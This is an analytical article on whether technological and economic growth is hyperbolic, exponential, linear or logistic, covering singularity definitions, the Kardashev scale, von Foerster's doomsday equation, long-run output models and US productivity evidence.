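# Growth of civilisation without a singularity: linear, sigmoid and Kardashev Type I trajectories

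## The possible shapes of growth and what counts as a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which each technological advance speeds up the next, until progress runs away within a short time. The historian Henry Adams held a version of the idea more than a century ago. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Later writers mostly tie the event to artificial intelligence, reasoning that machines able to do research could speed up their own improvement.

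Technology and output might instead grow by a constant amount each year (linear growth), or rise steeply for a time and then level off (sigmoid growth, after the S-shape of the curve). Energy use might climb slowly until it reaches the scale of the energy available to a whole planet, a level that astronomers call Kardashev Type I. These possibilities raise the questions of whether progress can continue without runaway growth, and whether humanity can survive if runaway growth never happens.

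The second question goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results of such a machine. Since the machine might either secure human survival or end it, survival needs to be examined separately from the speed of progress.

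### One equation for most of the curves

Let S stand for the level of whatever is growing, with a starting value of 1. A single equation covers most of the cases:

dS/dt = r·S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which S rises. On the right, r is the growth rate at the start, and β measures diminishing returns, meaning how much harder progress becomes as the level rises. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, r·S^(−β). If β is 0, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If β is positive, the rate falls as S rises; at β = 1 it falls just fast enough for S to gain the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If β is negative, the rate rises as S rises, and growth is explosive.

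For any β other than 0 the solution is S(t) = (1 + βrt)^(1/β). With a negative β the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(|β|·r) years, and at that date S is infinite. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the same family of curves and adds the logistic curve, the standard form of sigmoid growth. It needs an extra term that starts small and comes to dominate:

dS/dt = g·S·(1 − S/C)

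Here C is the ceiling. While S is far below C, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As S approaches C, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. The table below starts every curve at S = 1 with growth of 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, so it needs g = 2.22% to start at that rate.

| Curve | β | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Growth rate in year 100 |
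|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than linear | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.4% |
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| Between linear and exponential | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0% |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | none | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 1.1% |
| Exponential | 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 2.0% |
| Hyperbolic | −1 | 2.0 | infinite | – | – | – |

After 25 years three of the six curves agree to the first decimal place, and the linear one is only slightly lower. They are hard to tell apart with a short or noisy record. They diverge later, and by year 200 the exponential curve is eleven times as high as the linear one. The hyperbolic curve rises mostly at the very end, reaching 5 in year 40, 10 in year 45 and 50 in year 49.

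In the linear row, S grows by the same amount every decade and will eventually pass any level, but each gain is smaller relative to what people already have. The logistic curve never exceeds 10, even though in year 200 it is level with a curve that will keep rising forever.

There are reasons to expect both sorts of slowing in the very long run. Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Anything that needs material resources must eventually grow no faster than that, which corresponds to a β of one third. Knowledge and culture may escape this limit. But if there are only a finite number of useful facts about nature, and the remaining ones become harder to find, knowledge would follow a logistic curve.

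A levelling-off in one technology is weak evidence that technology as a whole is levelling off. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows its own S-curve but argues that successive S-curves, each steeper than the one before, add up to exponential growth. This argument depends on the next S-curve starting in time, which the shape of the earlier ones cannot guarantee.

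### Explosive growth that never reaches infinity

Ord shows that growth can be explosive without reaching a mathematical singularity. The two coincide in the equation above because of its particular form, in which every negative β leads to an infinite level at a finite date. Suppose instead that some capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Its growth rate rises without limit, but its level follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

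Growth reaches a singularity if S becomes infinite in a finite time. The time S needs to gain one more unit is roughly 1 divided by its current speed, and the total time is the sum of these times for every unit from the start upwards. On an exponential curve, the speed is proportional to S, so the times run 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This sum grows without limit, so S never reaches infinity. On the hyperbolic curve, the speed is proportional to S squared, so the times run 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. This sum stays below 2, so S reaches infinity in a finite time. A narrow range of formulas between the two, such as a speed proportional to S·log S, produces growth that overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity.

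Ord's second argument widens that band considerably. Real feedback happens in steps. An AI system helps to design its successor, engineers train the successor, and the successor takes over the design work. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time. In a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends entirely on the steps shrinking towards zero. If a step can never take less than, say, a week, only finitely many steps fit in before any given date, and no singularity occurs however much each step achieves.

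If the generation time has such a minimum, a fixed gain per step leads to linear growth and a fixed percentage gain leads to exponential growth. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain plausible for AI research. In the scenario he sketches, growth is first exponential at the speed of human researchers, then explosive while machines take over and the steps shorten, then exponential again at a much faster rate, until it reaches a plateau. A single process can therefore go through most of the shapes in the table.

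Progress could still be very fast without a singularity. Ord observes that a tenfold speed-up of AI research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year. Measuring returns over a limited stretch cannot establish whether a singularity will occur, because whether the sum of times converges depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen yet. A forecast of a singularity therefore always rests on an assumption about the curve's form.

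### Which quantity is growing

S can stand for population, economic output, energy use or machine capability. It can also stand for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, which economists use to measure technology. These quantities need not follow the same curve. For example, an economy can grow while its energy use stays constant if it keeps producing more output per unit of energy.

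Different quantities can grow at extremely different rates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the phrase "software-only singularity", Tom Davidson's name for hyperbolic growth in the efficiency of AI software, which would go to infinity while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might leave a system poor at work whose quality nobody can grade automatically, because recent training methods rely heavily on answers that a program can check. If so, a singularity in software would not amount to one in general capability, and still less to one in output.

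Sometimes a quantity becomes infinite only because of the measure chosen. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, its average time between failures is infinite, while the share of tasks it completes correctly has reached 100%. Ord also gives a milder example from chess. Measured in Elo points, the usual rating of players, chess programs have improved roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially over the same years. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that progress is linear or exponential means little until one knows the scale.

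### Meanings of the word "singularity"

The word "singularity" first appeared in print in this context in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In his overview, Sandberg lists nine meanings the word has acquired since then, many of which overlap, and notes that writers often mix several of them.

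One meaning of "singularity", runaway self-improvement, goes back to Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument explains why a feedback loop might exist, but not how strong it would be. If each improvement were sufficiently harder than the last, the loop would produce one of the slowing curves in the table.

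Vinge adopted Good's mechanism but emphasised the limits of prediction. Humans cannot foresee what minds greater than theirs will do, so the singularity is the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030 and saw superhuman intelligence as its essence. Vinge also described a future without it, which in present terms is a plateau. Hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and people would live in what seemed a golden age and was also the end of progress.

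Kurzweil uses "singularity" more loosely. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the Singularity is a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil states that growth rates will remain finite and will look vertical only to people whose minds technology has not enhanced. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which both Sandberg and Ord discuss, Kurzweil had already preferred a growth law of the S·log S type because it avoids infinity.

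Few people, if any, defend literally infinite progress. Some curves used in research do reach infinity. The most famous, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population in 1960, does so on 13 November 2026. But people who work with such curves seldom believe the part where they approach infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that the researchers behind one current model of AI feedback interpret its infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Sandberg compares such results with the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of a theory without making it useless elsewhere. On this view, some other process must take over before the date of infinity, but the model may still describe the years leading up to it.

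Sandberg's classification also includes a meaning almost opposite to the others, in which the singularity is the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Some writers, among them the physicist Theodore Modis, hold that technology follows such a curve. The logistic curve in the table passes this point in year 99, at half its ceiling, without any dramatic change. Sandberg cites a study of the history of physics by D. J. LePoire whose fitted curve has its midpoint in 1925, which would place the singularity in physics about a century ago.

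From here on, "singularity" means self-reinforcing growth that runs away within a short time. In a mathematical model, the word has a stricter meaning: a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The everyday sense has no exact cutoff for how short the time must be, but a transformation over a few years clearly qualifies and one over several centuries does not.

This choice excludes the mere arrival of machines more capable than humans, which many people would call a singularity. Sandberg describes how that could happen without acceleration, if human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below and eventually passes it. The crossing might seem sudden to onlookers, because they notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. Superhuman machines are therefore compatible with linear growth, and machines overtaking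 people at some task is not by itself evidence of runaway growth.

### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a classification of civilisations by energy use in 1964, as an aid to the search for extraterrestrial signals. Type II commands the output of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. Type I originally meant something modest. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes the wording, a level "close to the level presently attained on the earth", or about 4 × 10^12 watts. The astronomer Carl Sagan later moved Type I up to 10^16 watts and introduced decimal steps, which writers now express as an index:

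K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

P is power in watts, and each tenfold rise in P adds 0.1 to K. Humanity used about 1.7 × 10^13 watts in 2015, which gives K = 0.72. Reaching Sagan's Type I threshold of 10^16 watts would take a nearly 600-fold increase, or more than six centuries of growth at 1% a year. Other authors set the threshold at all the sunlight that strikes the planet. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts that at K = 1.066, while the usual figure for the sunlight, 1.7 × 10^17 watts, gives 1.12 in Sagan's formula. Both values are somewhat above Sagan's threshold, which is the one used below unless another is named.

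Type I is a level of energy use, 10^16 watts, and not a shape of growth. Explosive growth in energy use could reach it quickly, and exponential or linear growth could reach it later. Logistic growth reaches it only if its ceiling is high enough. Type I does not measure technical skill either. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilisation that wastes its power ranks the same as one that puts the same power into sophisticated computation.

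## What ten thousand years of population and output data show

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published the population formula that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and the formula matched them with a typical error of about 7%. Most later arguments that history points towards a singularity build on this result.

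When fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, crowding slows them down and their number follows a logistic curve. The three researchers suspected that people are different because people communicate. A larger population can share more inventions and cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They therefore made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and let the data determine k. The solution is

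N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of infinity. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and t₀ = 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026. Since k is so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. This is hyperbolic growth with a β of about −1. The table compares the formula with what happened.

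| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

World population fell below the curve in the later 1990s. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the curve in 1994. The growth rate had fallen below the rate the formula required much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%, but by 1990 the formula required 2.7% and the actual rate was below 1.8%. Fast growth in the 1960s had put population above the curve, so the break appeared in the population level about twenty years after it appeared in the growth rate.

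The passing of the exact day proves little. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the precise date was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave an error of 5.5 years either way, which extends the prediction to 2032, but the formula already fails to match current growth. At today's 8.3 billion people, it would put infinite population about 22 years away and require growth of 4.5% a year, while the real rate is below 1%. The growth rate has not kept rising with population for more than half a century.

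Von Foerster probably never believed it would. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that von Foerster's paper closes by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism to hold population steady. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, although no worldwide plan brought this about.

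Larger populations may once have produced faster progress, even though the forecast failed. The economist Michael Kremer developed this idea in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise the food supply, and in a society near subsistence more food means more people. Kremer assembled population figures going back a million years and estimated how strongly growth depends on population size. If the growth rate is proportional to N^B, where B = −β, then exponential growth has B = 0 and the doomsday formula has B close to 1. With data up to 1960, Kremer found B = 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. The larger regions, which could support more people from the start, had denser populations when Europeans arrived. This comparison does not depend on population estimates for the distant past, but it covers only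 a few regions.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Kremer's loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, better technology has mostly raised incomes, so a modern test of the idea needs to use output instead of population. Long output series show a similar acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in one such series rise roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes the same pattern as a doubling time that shrinks along a nearly straight line and would reach zero in the early 21st century.

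*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) offers the most careful statistical treatment. Roodman wrote it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in 2026. The data end in 2019, so the result does not reflect recent AI progress.

The series starts in 10,000 BCE with a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. Roodman's model of this series is, in simplified form,

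growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output. The first term stands for reinvestment, whose effect grows with the size of the economy if B is positive. The second, δ, covers steady losses such as forgotten skills and worn-out tools. The shocks occur at every instant and feed into all later growth, so that a plague or an early invention can shift the timetable by centuries. One set of parameters therefore produces many possible histories. Roodman chose the parameters that make each observation most probable given the one before it.

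The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At this value the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Most of the observed series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case, and the probability that it never does is about 10^−69.

That last number is far less informative than it looks because it makes no allowance for the equation being wrong. It is so small because output is now so far above the level at which losses could outweigh reinvestment that, within the model, hardly any run of bad luck could reverse growth. When Roodman started the series a million years ago and used yearly figures after 1950, the probability fell to about 10^−139, even though the same version implied a 98% chance that growth among humanity's ancestors would never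 take off.

The median date is steadier, at least when the early figures change. Lowering all the output data by their estimated margins of error, which are largest for ancient times, moved it only to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. Changing the end of the series matters more. The median explosion date was 2031 when the model was fitted to data up to 2000, and 2047 when it was fitted to data up to 2019.

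Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and then forecasting that date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and the observations since 1960 were low. The errors follow a pattern, whereas they would be random if the equation were right. The industrial revolution was faster than earlier history would suggest, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. In the United States, output per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, which is close to exponential growth. Total factor productivity (TFP), one measure of technology, looks closer to linear since 1930.

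A companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the human system is unstable, not as a forecast. Real innovations take time to spread, so output could become enormous, most plausibly through AI, but not infinite. It could also collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off, exhausted them and fell to almost nothing. That simulation did not allow people to change course as resources ran short, and Roodman hopes it is unrealistic. It shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting that it will last.

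Roodman grants that technology may be running into its limits, but points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. That is a fair warning against reading too much into sixty years. The same argument makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always describe a slowdown as a pause.

Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, raised a more specific objection. The model derives growth from the level of output, without using recently observed growth rates. On its central path, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years left until output becomes infinite). With 27 years left in 2020, that gives almost 7%, about twice the average of the previous two decades. Growth of 3.5% would instead put infinity 52 years away, and growth of 2%, typical of the richest economies, would put it 91 years away. Davidson's own adjustments also delayed the acceleration. The original model reaches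 annual growth of 30% in 2043, and the adjusted versions reach it in about 2075 or 2110. The dates move so far because the slow early doublings take up most of the time.

Davidson's second objection is that if growth accelerated in the past because higher output led to more people, and that link has broken, the old trend can't be used to predict when growth will accelerate again. AI might restore the feedback loop, since more output could buy more digital workers. But the model can't be used to forecast when that will happen, because it is built on the assumption that the loop never stopped. Davidson concludes that the model is useful for showing that a dramatic acceleration is possible but is otherwise not very informative, which seems right.

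### Growth in steps, and the quality of the early data

The same history can look like a few long periods of steady growth with a jump between each and the next. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such a model to world output over two million years. In the version Hanson prefers there are three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
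|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The fitted doubling time for the industrial era is shorter than any the world economy has yet achieved. Hanson attributes this to a slow transition that is still under way, in which industry and farming help each other grow, whereas farming mostly replaced hunting and did so abruptly. The fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

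Hanson's model allows long stretches without acceleration, because growth within each mode is exponential, but it does not imply that the present stretch will last. Each new mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the last. If another jump of that size occurs, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might happen vary widely with the method used. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other methods give dates between 2067 and 2120.

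A pattern of two or three jumps cannot support a forecast this precise. Hanson's forecasts also depend on a faster mode being possible. However, one test supports the general approach. Using only data up to 1900, an alternative version with four simple exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the following century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the industrial transition too late. Steady growth at a rate already visible in 1900 therefore explains 20th-century output rather well.

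Both kinds of model depend on ancient figures that may be little more than guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel questions the hypothesis that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. Growth clearly accelerated around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off transition fits at least as well.

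The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 could be due to an error in one estimate. The standard estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, which imply that the average growth rate was higher after 1 CE than before it. If the rate had been constant throughout, the population in 1 CE would have been about 230 million, or 36% above the standard figure. One widely used database puts the uncertainty for that date at 75% either way.

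Roodman replied that Garfinkel's test of B = 1 was too strict, because any B above zero produces a singularity if the trend continues, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but the early data are still weak. A regression on population figures up to 1700 puts B between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth (B = 0). Roodman also objected that one cannot call a fit good or bad without a stated theory of the errors, since almost any curve will seem to fit if random noise can account for whatever it misses.

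In a long reply beneath Garfinkel's essay, a commenter accepts that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too poor to use, but questions why anyone should then prefer a few separate jumps. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly after 1500, when growth rose gradually and the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition over a few centuries would look gradual too. Potatoes and maize, which reached the Old World after 1492, probably caused part of the increase, and their introduction was a one-time event.

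Neither side clearly won this debate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written by an advocate of the accelerating view who had followed the debate, still considers acceleration a reasonable fit to the historical record but calls the record ambiguous. There is strong evidence that growth sped up between roughly 1500 and 1960, but only weak evidence that it had been speeding up steadily for ten thousand years. Forecasting a singularity from history alone requires the longer pattern, because a single acceleration over a few centuries is just as compatible with a later levelling-off.

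### Logistic curves and the problem of the ceiling

Theodore Modis has long argued that growth should be expected to level off. On this view, every real-world exponential is the early part of a logistic, because whatever is growing eventually runs short of something. Modis applied the idea to history as a whole, measuring change by the gaps between milestones in lists that run from the Big Bang to the internet. A logistic curve through these milestones has its inflexion near 1990, which would make the years around then the period of fastest change, past or future.

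This is difficult to test against the milestones themselves, because the result depends on who draws up the list and, for example, whether they count modern AI as one new milestone or several. Population and output allow a better check, because their level at the inflexion is half the ceiling.

A logistic curve with its midpoint in 1990 fits the recent slowdown in population growth well, but not the long rise before it. In 1990 the world had 5.3 billion people, and its population was growing by about 1.75% a year. A curve based on those figures has a ceiling of 10.6 billion and correctly gives 8.3 billion for 2026. But it gives only 0.4 billion for 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people. The earlier fit is poor because population grew faster than exponentially in the last centuries of the rise.

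The inflexion in world output cannot have come in 1990. Output was about $27 trillion that year, so the ceiling would be twice that, $54 trillion. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion, having doubled since 2000, and the yearly gains were still growing. Modis's general claim may still prove true of output, but with a later inflexion.

Total output can keep growing even if every technology levels off, as in Kurzweil's succession of S-curves. The path it follows depends on when each technology arrives and how much it raises output. Suppose each technology multiplies output tenfold before it is exhausted. If a successor arrives every hundred years, output grows by an average of 2.3% a year for as long as successors keep coming. If the first gap is a hundred years and each later gap is half as long as the one before, infinitely many successors arrive within two hundred years, producing a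 singularity. If each gap is twice as long as the one before, output grows without a ceiling, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If each technology instead adds a fixed amount to output, evenly spaced arrivals produce linear growth.

The existence of S-curves is therefore inconclusive by itself. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay noted that many small S-curves could just as well form one big one. Another replied that productivity in semiconductors, farming and batteries has improved fairly continuously for decades.

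Modis also tried to estimate how far a curve is from its ceiling. An exponential has no "knee", because it looks the same at every point when rescaled. A logistic visibly departs from its early exponential path, and Modis places this knee at about 13% of the ceiling. When a logistic has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its beginning has reached f/(1 − f) of that ceiling. At f = 0.13 the exponential is therefore about 15% higher than the logistic, which is enough to notice in reasonably good data. A process that has just begun to bend would then have a ceiling nearly eight times its present level.

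This inference works only if one already knows that the curve is logistic. Linear growth that starts at 2% a year has no ceiling, yet after 31 years an exponential that starts at the same rate is 15% higher. A war or a depression could produce the same gap.

Even when growth is truly logistic, early data provide very little information about the ceiling. The table below adds a ceiling of 100 to the earlier comparison. Every curve again starts at 1 with growth of 2% a year.

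| Year | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 150 | 7.6 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 36.5 | 54.6 |

After fifty years, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the level by 7%, which is the typical error of von Foerster's formula against the data it was fitted to. Removing a ceiling of 100 entirely changes the level by less than 1%. Estimates of past world population differ by up to 30%.

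Growth rates help somewhat in estimating the ceiling, because on a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. But the estimate is very sensitive to small measurement errors. On the curve with a ceiling of 100, growth has slowed only from 2% to 1.97% by year 50. Measuring the later rate 0.05 percentage points too low would reduce the estimated ceiling from 100 to about 41. Measuring it 0.05 points too high would make growth seem to be accelerating, leaving no ceiling to estimate.

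The ceiling can be measured only once growth has slowed considerably, as population growth has. Before then, it has to be estimated from what is known about the limits on growth, such as the space in the milk bottle. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot knew the logistic curve and had good reason to think that human population growth did not follow it, but the growth rate of world population peaked eight years later.

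## Productivity records: is modern growth linear?

Population and output are indirect measures of technology, because they also depend on births, savings and working hours. Economists try to remove these influences by calculating total factor productivity (TFP). They usually assume that an economy's output follows

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours worked and A is TFP. The exponent α, usually about 0.3, is the weight of capital. Statistical offices estimate Y, K and L, and A is whatever remains. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, then capital accounts for 0.9 points of the growth and labour for 0.7, so TFP has grown by 1.4%.

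Total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder, so it includes much besides technology. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated capital can lower TFP while technology advances. TFP also hardly counts free services. When Wikipedia displaced printed encyclopedias, measured output fell because people stopped buying the books and Wikipedia added almost nothing to it.

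TFP is a poor guide to how much new knowledge people discover, and Guzey and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it to measure innovation. But it does show roughly how much more an economy produces from the same work and machines, and US estimates go back to 1890.

### Equal gains since 1947

Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, growth theory has assumed that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that it grows by a constant amount. In the United States, TFP has risen each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. The table rounds this to 2.5% and compares it with exponential growth that starts at the same rate.

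| Year | TFP, linear | Growth rate, linear | TFP, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 1967 | 1.5 | 1.7% | 1.6 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 0.8% | 7.2 |

After 40 years TFP has doubled, so the same yearly gain is half as large in percentage terms. Constant gains therefore produce a falling growth rate. If growth is linear, the productivity slowdown after the early postwar decades, which economists have long tried to explain, needs no further explanation.

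Philippon checked this by imagining two forecasters in 1983, one who assumes linear growth and one who assumes exponential growth. Each fits a curve to the data from 1947 to 1983 and extends it to 2019. Both curves fit the earlier data about equally well, but the linear forecast stayed close to actual TFP while the exponential one ended far above it.

If TFP grows linearly, incomes grow faster than linearly, because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more capital per worker. In the long run, output per hour rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), or about A^1.43, where A is TFP, so it rises 2.7-fold when TFP doubles. Output per hour has a β of 0.7, between linear growth (1) and exponential growth (0). Living standards would improve by a larger amount every year, while their percentage growth fell towards zero. In Philippon's linear forecast, with a constant population, American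 output in 2060 is 1.59 times its 2020 level, compared with 2.0 times in the exponential forecast.

This helps explain why income per person looks close to exponential over the long run. A quadratic curve fits American income per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential, which misses the end of the series by 13%. Philippon gives this result little weight, because many curves fit data one has already seen.

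Philippon's linear series includes the effect of better education. In a second data set with that effect removed, the yearly gain, measured as a share of the 1947 level, drifts down from about 2.6% to about 1.6% in 2019. The drift is small enough to be due to chance. But if schooling cannot expand again as it did in the 20th century, TFP may grow more slowly than linearly.

### The 2026 forecasting test

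Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, put the claim through a more demanding test. They compared two models:

linear: A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + shock

exponential: A(t) = A(t−1)·(1 + g(t))·shock

The trends b and g drift at random from year to year, so either model can adapt when progress speeds up or slows down. The data cover the United States from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942 to 1946. For each year, the researchers estimated the trends from the data up to that point and forecast TFP ten years ahead. They then scored each model by the probability it had given the actual outcome.

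They started with a weight of 90% on the exponential model and shifted the weight according to the scores. To keep a few noisy years from determining the result, they reduced the scores' influence to a quarter of its usual strength. The weight on the linear model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s. Growth before the First World War was so slow that the two curves were nearly alike, and neither model predicted the faster trend that began in the 1930s. After the 1970s, the linear model's weight rose to near 100% and has stayed there except for a short dip in the 2000s. Solow's data, from 1909 to 1949, could not have separated the models, so his assumption was reasonable at the time.

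Part of the linear model's advantage could come from how it models shocks rather than from its trend. The yearly percentage changes in American TFP became much steadier after the Second World War, with a standard deviation of 1.5% compared with 4.9% before it. Measured in fixed units, the yearly changes varied about as much as before. An exponential model with percentage shocks of constant size therefore predicts too much variation in recent decades, which lowers its score even if its trend is right. But the linear model's central forecasts are also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.068 compared with 0.158 for the exponential model.

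Another worry is that a linear model with a changing slope can imitate almost any curve. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the linear trend could change abruptly only once, while the exponential trend could change twice. The linear model still received a weight near 100%.

That figure compares the linear model with only one alternative. The researchers accept that they could not reject models that curve upwards less strongly than an exponential. The test is therefore good evidence against a β of 0 for American TFP, but it does not establish that β is exactly 1, since a value such as 0.5 might fit the data as well.

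Professional forecasters also seem to expect roughly linear growth. Jones and colleagues converted ten-year productivity forecasts from an American survey into TFP forecasts, which matched the linear model much better than the exponential one. Where the survey and the linear model disagreed, the model was more accurate.

The evidence from other countries is broader but harder to interpret. Philippon's 2022 study found that across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year errors were on average 30 to 60% larger than the linear model's. The February 2026 draft of the later paper repeats that range, but its results for individual countries imply a bigger gap, with errors about 80% larger in the median country. The draft's text gives Ireland as the only exception, but its table shows Greece. Outside this group, Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 in nearly a straight line. China's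 record is inconclusive because its growth took off only around 1980.

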